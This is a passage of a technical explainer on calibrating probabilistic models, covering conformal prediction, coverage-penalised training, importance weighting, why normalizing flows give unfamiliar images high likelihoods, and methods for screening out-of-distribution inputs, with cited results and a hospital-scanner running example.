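If the developer knows the groups, the simplest correction is to set a separate threshold for each one. This takes more data. In a calibration set of 99 cases, a group that makes up one-tenth of patients has about ten members. With ten scores and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest score, so one unusual patient determines the size of the region for everyone in the group. Getting 99 cases from that group would take about 990 cases in total.

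*CP4SBI* (Cabezas, Santos and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of adapting the threshold when nobody has specified the groups. The first trains a decision tree to group observations by how large their scores tend to be, and sets a threshold for each group. The second scores a true value by the share of the model's samples that have a higher density than that value. This amounts to resetting the credible level, as Delaunoy describes, and adding the allowance for a limited number of cases. In the example with two kinds of bell curve, the second method would give 90% coverage for both.

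The researchers tested these methods on ten standard problems, using 8,000 simulations to train a flow and 2,000 to calibrate it. They had samples from the true posteriors, so they could measure coverage for individual observations. Both methods came closer to 90% coverage than the alternatives on eight of the ten problems. On the predator–prey model, a single threshold did better. With only 2,000 simulations in total, the decision tree had no clear advantage over a single threshold. They also used the same cases to grow the tree and to set its thresholds, which their proof does not allow, although they report that it made little difference.

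No method can guarantee the right coverage for every possible observation without strong assumptions about the data. Cabezas and colleagues explain that a method that tried would either return trivial, often unbounded regions or have too little coverage for some inputs. Delaunoy adds that most attempts to approximate this guarantee rely on another machine-learning model, which has its own errors.

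A conformal region also has only one coverage level, so unlike a posterior, it does not provide the probability that a lesion is larger than 8 mm. Thong and colleagues note a similar limit in the bootstrap method that had the most accurate coverage for images: it cannot supply the uncertainty measures used in Bayesian decision theory.

### When the data change

The guarantee no longer holds when the data change, because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose a hospital calibrates its 90% intervals on one scanner and then buys another, with errors 1.5 times as large but the same sampling spread. If the errors follow a bell curve, coverage falls from 90% to 73%. The held-out scores from the old scanner don't reveal this drop, so someone has to screen for the change separately.

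Small changes to a prompt can shift a language model's probability estimates. In Dixon's tests of two models, the estimates stayed within a preset margin in 94% and 100% of cases after rewording, but in only 71% and 81% when the evidence came before the definitions. A threshold calibrated on prompts in one order is therefore not guaranteed to hold for the other.

Conformal prediction with simulated cases, like a coverage test, cannot reveal a simulator's mistakes. Cabezas and colleagues state that their guarantees hold with respect to the assumed prior.

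### Training for coverage

Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, build the coverage test into training. For each simulated case, their program estimates u, the share of the model's posterior probability that has a lower density than the true value. Like the ranks in simulation-based calibration, u is uniform for a calibrated model, so after sorting a batch of N cases the i-th value should be close to i/N. Training then minimises

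−(average log-density of the true values) + λ × average of (i/N − uᵢ)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An overconfident model has too many small values of u, because the truth often falls where its density is low. A one-sided version penalises only this error and leaves conservative models alone.

Falkiewicz and colleagues prove that a model with zero penalty under infinite sampling is calibrated, or at least conservative if the penalty is one-sided. Real training doesn't meet these conditions. They tested the one-sided penalty on six of the simulators used by Hermans and colleagues, with eight simulation budgets and 10,000 test cases each. The classifier became conservative in every setting except the toy problem at the smallest budget. The flow remained below the target on gravitational waves at every budget, which the researchers expect a larger λ to fix. The two-sided penalty,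 which aims for exact calibration, helped on only some problems.

A larger λ makes the posterior less informative. The penalty is zero for a model that returns the prior, so only the first term in the formula rewards learning from the data. In one experiment, raising λ made the posterior more conservative but lowered the density it gave to the true values. With a moderate λ, the flow sometimes gave the true values a higher density than it did without the penalty, possibly because the penalty reduces overfitting. With the penalty, training took about twice as long on a graphics processor. Delaunoy considers this penalty more desirable than his own, which does not target coverage directly but takes less computation.

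The penalty averages over all cases in a batch, so a model with 95% coverage for most patients and 45% for the rest could avoid it. It also uses simulated cases, so it does not correct errors in the simulator.

Falkiewicz and colleagues did not test the method with many parameters. Having many parameters would likely cause difficulty because they estimate u from 16 draws from the prior, weighted by the model's density. If the data narrow each of ten parameters to half of its prior range, the posterior occupies 1/1,024 of the prior's volume, and all 16 draws miss it 98% of the time. The method also needs a model that computes densities, so it cannot be used with models that only produce samples.

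### Reweighting a flow's samples

Importance weighting corrects the posterior for one observation at a time. Most simulators can't supply the probability it needs, but gravitational-wave analysis is an exception. Physicists can calculate the signal that two colliding black holes would produce in a detector. When they subtract that signal from the data, the remainder should be detector noise, whose statistics they can measure.

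Each sample θᵢ from the flow q receives the weight

wᵢ = p(data | θᵢ) × p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ | data)

By Bayes' rule, the numerator is proportional to the correct posterior, so the weights are small for values the flow samples too often and large for values it samples too rarely. As the number of samples grows, weighted averages and percentiles approach those of the correct posterior, provided the flow has nonzero density wherever the posterior does.

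The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Four samples with weights 1, 1, 1 and 5 have an effective sample size of 8² / 28, or about 2.3. The last one carries five-eighths of the total weight, so the result depends mostly on that sample.

A low value is also a warning about the flow, because the weights would all be equal if the flow were correct. Very unequal weights show that the flow's posterior for this observation differs from the one given by Bayes' rule, perhaps because training was too short or the data are unlike the simulations. This check works for a single observation, which coverage tests cannot do, and it does not require knowing the true values. Importance weighting corrects the posterior for each observation separately, so it also avoids the problem of hidden groups, and it can make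 a posterior narrower as well as wider.

Importance sampling corrects a conservative flow more easily than an overconfident one. If the correct posterior is a bell curve and the flow's standard deviation is twice as large, the effective sample size is about 66% of the number of samples. If the flow's standard deviation is less than 71% of the correct one, the average squared weight is infinite. This percentage then tends to keep falling as more samples are drawn, because an occasional sample from the tails receives an enormous weight.

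Small errors also multiply across dimensions. A flow that is 10% too wide in each of 15 independent parameters retains about 80% of its effective samples, and one that is 40% too wide retains 13%. For an image with 102,400 independent pixels, a 1% error per pixel would leave about one effective sample in 400 million. The method is therefore practical only for a modest number of parameters.

A high effective sample size can be misleading, because the formula uses only values that the flow has sampled. Suppose the correct posterior has two equally probable peaks, and the flow samples only one but matches its shape. The weights are then equal and the effective sample size is close to 100%, although half of the probability is missing. The weights also depend on the assumed noise and signal models. If the detector's noise is larger than the physicists assume, a flow trained on the same assumption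 will match the formula, and the weighted posterior will be too narrow.

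## Why unfamiliar inputs can receive high likelihoods

Conformal prediction loses its guarantee when new cases come from a different source than the held-out ones, so a hospital with a new scanner needs a way to notice unfamiliar scans. In 1994 Bishop proposed fitting a density model to the training inputs and refusing to make predictions for new inputs with a low density. This seems sound because training raises the density around the training inputs, and a density must integrate to 1, so it should be low elsewhere. Normalizing flows later made the method practical for images.

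### House numbers score higher than photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a generative model can assign much higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to new images of the kind it was trained on. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed the likelihood of out-of-distribution inputs (inputs from a different source than the training data), in this case pictures of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. In bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher likelihood, the training photographs averaged 3.386, new CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the average log-likelihood of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits per image higher than that of the new photographs.

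A flow trained on pictures of clothing gave a similar result, with 2.958 bits per dimension for new clothing and 1.833 for handwritten digits. Flows trained on faces also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces, and flows trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihoods to both house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs than to ImageNet images. The whole range of scores was shifted, so a few odd images cannot explain this. Averaging five flows barely changed the result. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same behaviour in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, an autoregressive model of images.

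The effect disappears when the two collections swap roles. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports measurements in both directions for two kinds of flow. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random familiar image gets a higher likelihood than a random unfamiliar one. A value below 0.5 means that the unfamiliar image more often gets the higher likelihood.

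| Training images | Unfamiliar images | RealNVP | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |

### The same effect in a perfect model

Unfamiliar inputs can receive high likelihoods even when the model has no fault. Suppose the training data come from a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and the model has learned this distribution exactly. New inputs that also centre on zero, but have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1 in each coordinate, will on average receive higher likelihoods than the training data.

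The model's log-density is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2. The squared length ‖x‖² averages 3,072 for the training data and 768 for the new inputs, so the new inputs score (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 nats higher on average. The difference in log-density between one new input and one training input has a standard deviation of 40 nats, so the new input practically always has the higher log-density.

If the model instead learns the narrow distribution, its log-density is a constant minus 2‖x‖², and inputs from the wide distribution score 4,608 nats lower than its own data. The example therefore reproduces the asymmetry in the table.

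Nalisnick and colleagues argue that the house numbers receive higher likelihoods than the photographs because their pixel values have roughly the same average but vary less. They analysed a restricted version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every image. Their approximation predicts a higher likelihood for the house numbers whatever parameters the flow learns. When they moved the pixels of real images towards mid-grey, the likelihood rose as predicted.

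Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024) object in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* that this analysis implicitly treats the two terms of the flow's formula as similar across image collections. They measured both terms and found that they differed considerably.

### Simple images need fewer bits

The negative base-2 logarithm of an image's probability is the number of bits that an ideal compression program based on the model would need to store the image. A photo of a plain wall takes few bits because each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, while a photo of a leafy tree takes many. A simple image can therefore have a high likelihood even if nothing like it appears in the training data.

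Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues tested this idea on 12 collections of images in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019). Under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, images of a single colour had the highest likelihoods, followed by three collections with large black backgrounds: handwritten characters, digits and clothing. Random noise had the lowest, followed by traffic signs and varied photographs. Across all the collections, images that compressed to smaller files tended to have higher likelihoods, with a correlation stronger than −0.9. Karczewski and colleagues found a similar correlation for blurred faces in a diffusion model.

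In a further experiment, Serrà and colleagues replaced blocks of random noise with their average colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew from one pixel to the whole image. They attribute this rise to falling complexity, but averaging also pulls colours towards mid-grey. The standard deviation is about 74 grey levels for a single noisy pixel value and about 2 for the average over a whole image. The experiment cannot separate the effect of simplicity from that of low variance. The digits are better evidence for simplicity, because their black backgrounds are far from mid-grey and they still received likelihoods near the top.

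Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, express the same idea with an identity. For inputs from any source Q,

average log-likelihood = −(divergence of the model from Q) − (entropy of Q)

In the Gaussian example, the model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new inputs is 977 nats, but the new inputs' entropy is 2,129 nats lower than that of the training data. The difference of 1,152 nats is the new inputs' advantage in log-likelihood.

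The averages reported by Nalisnick and colleagues give a rough estimate of the two terms on real images, since Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure them. The table converts these averages into bits per image.

| Test images | Flow trained on | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | House numbers | 6,319 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 7,339 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 10,641 |

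The entropy of the house numbers is at most about 6,319 bits, so the photograph flow's divergence from them is at least 1,020 bits. The flow fits house numbers much worse than a flow trained on them, but this penalty is too small to outweigh the 4,322-bit difference between the first and last rows.

### Flows learn local patterns

Low entropy explains why images of house numbers could receive high likelihoods, but not why a network trained only on photographs fits them with a penalty of just 1,020 bits. Kirichenko and colleagues examined the flow's internal workings to find out why.

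In a coupling layer, a network uses one part of the image to shift and scale the other, and many image flows divide the pixels in a checkerboard pattern. A larger scale factor raises the likelihood by increasing the volume term, but it also pushes the pixel values away from the centre of the bell curve, which lowers the likelihood unless the shift has already cancelled most of each value. The likelihood is therefore high when the network predicts the missing pixels accurately. Neighbouring pixels make this easy in almost any picture, particularly in areas of flat colour. A flow trained only on images of clothing easily predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits.

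Kirichenko and colleagues then changed the flow to make this shortcut harder:

- **Hiding half of the image at a time.** The network could no longer use neighbouring pixels, but it still reconstructed the missing half of a digit. An earlier layer had stored information about that half in the visible half.
- **Hiding one quarter at a time, in rotation.** Stored information now had to pass through several layers before the flow could use it. The flow trained on clothing gave clothing a higher average likelihood than digits. The flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.
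- **A narrow bottleneck in each network.** This limited how much of its input a network could copy. It also corrected the ranking for clothing but not for faces.

Since the training objective stayed the same, these results show that a flow's design affects which unfamiliar images it assigns high likelihoods to, but not that better design solves the problem.

The flows could tell the collections apart when trained to do so. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one to raise the likelihood of photographs and lower that of house numbers, and it separated the two clearly. But this training did not teach the flow to reject other kinds of unfamiliar image. Faces, which were not part of the training, still received likelihoods similar to those of the photographs.

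They also trained flows on 1,792 features that a classification network had extracted from each image. The AUROC for distinguishing photographs from house numbers rose from 0.06 with pixels to 0.73 with the features, and the AUROC for distinguishing faces from house numbers rose from 0.06 to almost 1. There are more than half as many features as pixel values, so high dimensionality alone cannot explain the failure on pixels.

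Osada and colleagues point out that PixelCNN also gives high likelihoods to unfamiliar images, so the architecture of flows cannot be the only cause. In their tests of five flow designs, simpler images always mapped to denser regions of the flow's latent space. The PixelCNN result is a good objection to blaming coupling layers alone, but a weaker one to the broader claim about local patterns, because PixelCNN also predicts each pixel from nearby ones.

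### The model never generates these images

A flow trained on photographs gives images of house numbers very high likelihoods, but its samples look like its training photographs and never like house numbers. This can happen because the likelihood is a density, and the probability of sampling from a region also depends on the region's volume. The area around the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian, for example, has a high density but so little volume that samples almost never fall in it.

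The figures for Glow show that a class of inputs can have a high density under a model even when its total probability is tiny. Suppose a model gives photographs the same likelihoods as the photograph flow in the last table, but gives house numbers a density of zero. It is then mixed with the house-number flow, so that one sample in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ comes from that flow and the rest come from the first model. The weight of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ adds 3,322 bits to the 6,319 for house numbers, giving 9,641 bits. Photographs would still take 10,641. The mixture would therefore give house numbers a log-likelihood 1,000 bits higher than photographs, although it would practically never generate a house number.

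*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a density can be high in a region that contains almost no probability. Realistic images lie close to surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixel values. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which it can change while staying on such a surface, and it is lower for simple images than for complex ones.

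Suppose the model's density extends a distance σ along each direction on the surface and a much smaller distance ε in every other direction. The volume around an image is then proportional to (σ/ε) raised to the local dimension of the surface. If σ/ε is 10 and the surface has 100 fewer dimensions around an unfamiliar image than around a familiar one, the volume around the unfamiliar image is smaller by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. Even if the model assigned only 10⁻⁵⁰ of its probability to that region, the density there would be at least 10⁵⁰ times higher than around the familiar image.

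This suggests a detector that flags an image if either its likelihood or its local dimension is low. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the local dimension from the matrix of derivatives of the map from the inner space to the image. They count the directions in which a small step in the inner space noticeably changes the image. For a diffusion model, they add slight noise to the image many times and compute the score at each noisy copy. The scores point back towards the surface, so the number of independent directions among them shows how many directions lead off it. Subtracting this number from the total number of dimensions gives the local dimension.

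The table compares the AUROC of the likelihood alone with that of the two-part detector.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Digits | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

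The improvement on digits and house numbers is strong evidence that the local dimension contains information missing from the likelihood. But the scores are optimistic because, for each false-alarm rate, they are calculated with whichever pair of thresholds catches the most unfamiliar images. A hospital would have to choose its thresholds before seeing any unfamiliar images. The result for faces is also much weaker, so a difference in dimension may not explain every case.

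### Is it an error in the model?

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes these high likelihoods to errors in estimating the density. If the distribution behind the training photographs could never produce an image of a house number, a perfect model would give every such image a density of zero, so any high likelihood would be an estimation error.

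Even a simple one-dimensional model can assign high likelihood to inputs unlike its training data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) describes a fitted bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 whose densest point, zero, is highly atypical of the data. This would happen, for example, if half the data lay close to −1 and half close to 1.

The entropy explanation, by contrast, applies even to a perfect model if the familiar and unfamiliar sources overlap. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that without overlap a perfect model's divergence would be infinite, so its average log-likelihood for house numbers would be minus infinity. Nobody observes this, and they accept that poor fit may be part of the cause. Le Lan and Dinh reply that slight Gaussian noise makes any two sources overlap, which shows how much the explanation depends on an assumption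 that is hard to check.

The dispute matters less in practice than it seems, because the error could be too small for training to correct. The photograph flow needed 7,339 bits to encode a house number. The combined model above would need the same number if house numbers made up about 10⁻³⁰⁷ of its samples. Removing that share would improve the average log-likelihood of the photographs by only about 10⁻³⁰⁷ nats. The real flow is not such a mixture, but the calculation shows how little probability is enough to give house numbers likelihoods this high. Kirichenko and colleagues prove the related result that, for any density that fits the training images and any finite set of other images, another density fits the training images equally well and is arbitrarily high at the others.

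Kamkari and colleagues reject poor fit as the explanation because their flows and diffusion models usually gave lower likelihoods to images they had generated themselves than to unfamiliar ones. Likelihood can therefore fail even when the familiar images come from the model itself, so a mismatch with the training data cannot be the whole cause. But the generated images also scored lower than real images similar to the training data. A perfect model would give both sets the same distribution of likelihoods, so this difference is also evidence of a poor fit.

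Most of the explanations are therefore compatible. Entropy and local dimension explain why simple images can have a high density, and the reliance on local patterns explains how a trained network comes to assign them one. The remaining disagreement is over whether a perfect model would also assign them a high density.

### Flows and diffusion models in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still report this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested RealNVP flows of several sizes, trained on faces, and found no strong link between a flow's quality and its ability to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. It also reports that a Diffusion Transformer, a newer kind of diffusion model, can fail catastrophically at detection. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) starts from the observation that flows often give unfamiliar inputs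 unexpectedly high likelihoods.

*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) compared many independently trained networks. The images that the networks ranked highest in density tended to have smooth backgrounds and little fine detail, even when a network had trained on a single image. The paper defines density broadly to include different families of models, so the comparison is not purely a test of exact likelihoods.

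The model may still contain the information needed to recognise an unfamiliar image. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) report in *The Signal in the Noise* that continuous flows turn unfamiliar images into noise that is highly atypical in ways the likelihood does not capture. This agrees with an earlier observation by Kirichenko and colleagues, who could make out the edges of a digit in the inner representation of a flow trained on clothing.

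Likelihood detects some unfamiliar inputs well. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove that it is the best possible score if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly over the whole space. In pixel space, such inputs are random noise, which Serrà and colleagues' flow model separated perfectly from photographs. A hospital's unfamiliar scans would rarely look like noise. If the results for photographs also hold for scans, a likelihood threshold might flag a grainy scan from a faulty detector but miss one blurred by movement.

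The effect also seems to be less common outside images. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) describes the effect as rare in tables of measurements. Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier tested two tables of particle-physics data, with 15 and 50 columns, and in every case the flow gave the familiar class a higher average likelihood. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, so the unfamiliar input still received the higher likelihood in 12–29% of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input.

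## How to screen for inputs the model does not know

A calibration test covers only the kinds of input in its test set. In the earlier example, the coverage of a hospital's 90% intervals fell to 73% after it bought a new scanner, and the calibration data did not reveal the drop. Language models can fail similarly. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes models trained to summarise BBC articles that commonly replied "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

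A screen scores each input and refers it to a person if the score falls outside the range for familiar inputs. The likelihood is the simplest score, but simple images often receive high likelihoods whatever they show, so a useful screen needs another score or another way to use the likelihood.

### Rejecting likelihoods that are too high

The typicality test proposed by Nalisnick and colleagues rejects unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. It flags a batch of inputs as outside the model's typical set if the batch's average −log p differs from the model's entropy by more than ε. They estimate the entropy by averaging −log p over the training images. To set ε, they draw many batches of held-out familiar images, compute this difference for each batch, and take the 99th percentile, so the test falsely flags about 1% of familiar batches.

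In the earlier example of a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, the log-density of a single familiar input has a standard deviation of 39 nats, so ε is about 101 nats. The narrower inputs score 1,152 nats above the average, and the test catches practically all of them. But it flags only about 7% of inputs that consist of 1,536 random values from a standard bell curve, each used twice in a row. The repetition is obvious, but these inputs have the same average log-density as familiar ones.

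The test is also weak for small batches of real images. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten such images. Larger batches help because averaging reduces the random variation in the score, so the test is least useful for a single scan.

Larger batches do not help if unfamiliar inputs have the same average likelihood as the training data. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test flagged only 1% of 25-image batches of letters, but wrongly flagged 5% of clothing batches. With a flow trained on faces, CIFAR-10 photographs had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new faces did.

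Screening also depends on what an input's score is compared with. *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes* (2021) warns that distance from the value a model predicts is suitable for testing the model's fit but not for screening inputs. For example, if a flow predicts an average squared length of 3,072 in its inner space but familiar inputs actually average 3,300, an unfamiliar input at 3,072 would look more normal than the familiar ones. The paper recommends a two-sided p-value, which is small if an input's score is unusually high or low compared with familiar inputs' scores.

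In some applications, only unusually low or only unusually high likelihoods are a useful sign of an unfamiliar input. *FlowGuard* (2026) screens queries to a system that detects network intrusions, and flags only queries with unusually low likelihoods. It notes that the choice of direction has to be calibrated for the particular data and model.

### Subtracting what any image would score

A likelihood ratio compares the model with a second, background model:

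score(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

In 2019, Ren and colleagues proposed screening images by comparing the original model's likelihood with that of a background model trained on a perturbed version of the same data. Both models should give high likelihoods to flat areas and smooth edges, so subtracting the background model's log-likelihood from the original model's should leave a score that reflects what is specific to the familiar images. This assumes that the perturbation destroys the specific content but leaves generic features intact.

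Serrà and colleagues instead subtract the effect of simplicity, as measured by a general-purpose compression program such as PNG. Their score, in bits per dimension, is

score(x) = −log₂ p(x)/D − compressed size(x)/D

where D is the number of values in the image and a higher score means a less familiar image. The earlier flow needed 3.46 bits per dimension for an average photograph and 2.39 for a house number. If PNG needs 5.0 and 3.5, the scores are −1.54 and −1.11, so the house number now looks less familiar. This is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressed size corresponds to a probability. It assumes that the program responds to the same kind of simplicity as the flow, and it requires a suitable program, which may not exist for unusual kinds of data.

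Both corrections can damage a screen that already works. Kim tested them on ten pairs of image collections. With photographs as the familiar images and house numbers as the unfamiliar ones, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.03, which the ratio raised to 0.85 and the compressed-size correction to 0.79. With handwritten digits as familiar and clothing as unfamiliar, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.98, which the ratio lowered to 0.09 and the compressed-size correction to 0.34. Someone who doesn't know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like can't tell in advance whether either correction will help.

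### Testing the flow's noise

A flow should turn a familiar image into random noise. More precisely, the 3,072 inner values of a small colour image should look like independent draws from a standard bell curve. Bomatter and colleagues test this directly for a single image, using two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic checks the distribution of the values:

A² = −D − Σ ((2i − 1)/D) × [log Φ(zᵢ) + log(1 − Φ(z_D₊₁₋ᵢ))]

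Here z₁ to z_D are the inner values in ascending order, and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. A² is large if the values have the wrong average, spread or shape.

The other statistic tests for dependence between values. It measures the strength of each frequency in the noise, then divides the standard deviation of these strengths by their mean. It is about 1 for independent values and higher if they contain a pattern. For the inputs that repeat every value, it would be about 1.41, with random variation of only about 0.03, so it easily detects these inputs, which the typicality test missed.

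Bomatter and colleagues combine the two statistics by converting each to a percentile among held-out familiar images and using the higher percentile as the score. Taking the higher one raises the false-alarm rate. If the statistics were independent, about 2% of familiar images would be above the 99th percentile on at least one. The threshold therefore has to be set using the combined scores of held-out familiar images.

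The table gives the AUROC of several screens that use the same flow for each set of familiar images.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Compressed size | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| House numbers | Faces | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
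| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

The noise test was best or very nearly best on every pair, but it was weak at distinguishing faces from photographs. The correction for compressed size had an AUROC of 0.08 in the last row, while Kim reports 0.80 for the same two collections with a different flow. A hospital may therefore learn little from a published AUROC about how the same method would perform with its own model.

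Bomatter and colleagues also applied 19 kinds of damage to the CIFAR-10 photographs, such as fog, blur and compression. The noise test had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for the likelihood. For motion blur, the noise test scored 0.90. The likelihood scored 0.26, because blurring tends to raise it. The noise test did worst on altered contrast, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.69 for typicality.

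The test can raise false alarms for familiar photographs with large plain areas, because the flow does not turn those areas into proper noise. A more basic problem is that the result depends on which mapping the flow happened to learn in training, since Le Lan and Dinh proved that equally good flows can map the same image to different noise.

The test also needs a flow that fits its data. Kurscheidt and Vergari check this in *Making Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know via Hypothesis Testing*, using statistics of the flow's inner values. They compute a p-value for each held-out familiar input. If the flow fits, the p-values are uniformly distributed, like the ranks in simulation-based calibration. They then recalibrate the statistic to screen single inputs and report that this works when the fit is good enough.

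Diffusion models allow other scores, and a common one adds noise to an input, removes it with the model, and measures how far the result is from the original. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, point out that a model may reconstruct unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones, or even better. They add a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are, and report an average AUROC about six percentage points above the strongest alternatives. Another method, DiffPath, uses the path an input takes through the denoising steps. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) argues that this path is often insufficient for models trained by flow matching, because their training pushes valid paths towards straight lines.

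### Densities over features

A developer can learn the density of images' features instead of their pixels. An encoder network first turns each image into a shorter list of features. Two photographs of dogs may have very different pixels but similar features. The screen flags an image x if log p(encoder(x)) is below a threshold.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that the likelihood is competitive when used this way. They trained diffusion models on the features of ImageNet photographs and tested them on four unfamiliar collections. They compared the likelihood with two scores that need no labels: the distance to the nearest familiar feature lists, and the size of the part of a feature list outside the main directions of variation. The table shows the average AUROC with three encoders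 trained without labelled images.

| Encoder | Likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Outside main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| DINO | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DINOv2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

The choice of encoder affected the results far more than the choice of score. In a medical test, Ding and colleagues treated tissue images without tumours as familiar and images with tumours as unfamiliar. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.89 with an encoder trained on tissue images and 0.61 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. Even with the tissue-trained encoder, a threshold that correctly classified 95% of one group misclassified 45% of the other.

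A screen based on features can't detect anything the encoder has discarded, a problem known as feature collapse. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020) discuss it in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, for densities over the internal states of the network that makes the prediction. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to the states of image classifiers and conditional flows to those of regression networks. Densities over early layers were more likely to flag new data as unfamiliar, while those over later layers behaved more like an ensemble's uncertainty, because later layers keep mostly what the task needs. Training the network to keep more information improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs but made the uncertainty harder to interpret for inputs close to the training data.

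Researchers have recently built much larger models of this kind for language models. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on a billion internal states of Llama models. Generated states were almost indistinguishable from real ones in a two-dimensional plot. When the researchers edited a language model's internal states to change its behaviour, the diffusion model could make the edited states more realistic, which made the text more fluent. It also helped find individual units that respond to particular concepts. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to models of proteins.

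Luo and colleagues suggest that a high training loss for a state might mark it as unusual, but they leave testing this to future work. Their model's good samples and useful edits do not establish that its likelihoods would work as a screen, since image flows also produce good samples and their likelihoods can still fail to flag unusual inputs. The model also treats each token's state separately, so it could miss an unusual sequence of states that are each ordinary.

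### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

Kim's method uses features to correct the likelihood of a flow over pixels. Noise makes an image harder to predict, which lowers its likelihood, so the method adds more noise to images that look less familiar:

1. Store the features of the familiar images, using a network pretrained on ImageNet.
2. Find the highest similarity λ between the new image's features and the stored ones, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction.
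3. Add random noise with standard deviation (1 − λ) × 0.4 to every pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
4. Compute the flow's likelihood for the noisy image, and flag the image if it is low.

An image with a similarity of 0.95 would receive noise of about 5 grey levels out of 255, and one with a similarity of 0.80 about 20. The AUROC for separating photographs from house numbers rose from 0.03 to 0.99, compared with 0.89 and 0.93 for two versions of the typicality test.

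However, the similarity λ alone did at least as well on nine of the ten pairs. Giving the flow only the noise, without the image, also worked about as well. This makes sense because the amount of noise depends only on λ, so the flow's likelihood is mostly λ on a different scale. The high scores therefore come mostly from the features, and Kim does not claim that the method beats similarity alone.

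To test whether the flow adds anything, Kim replaced the similarity λ with random numbers that separated the two groups less well, with an AUROC of about 0.76. The full method then scored between 0.78 and 0.82, better than the random numbers alone. But the familiar images in all three tests were house numbers, and the flow's unmodified likelihood had already scored much higher on those pairs, above 0.99.

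### Judging a screen

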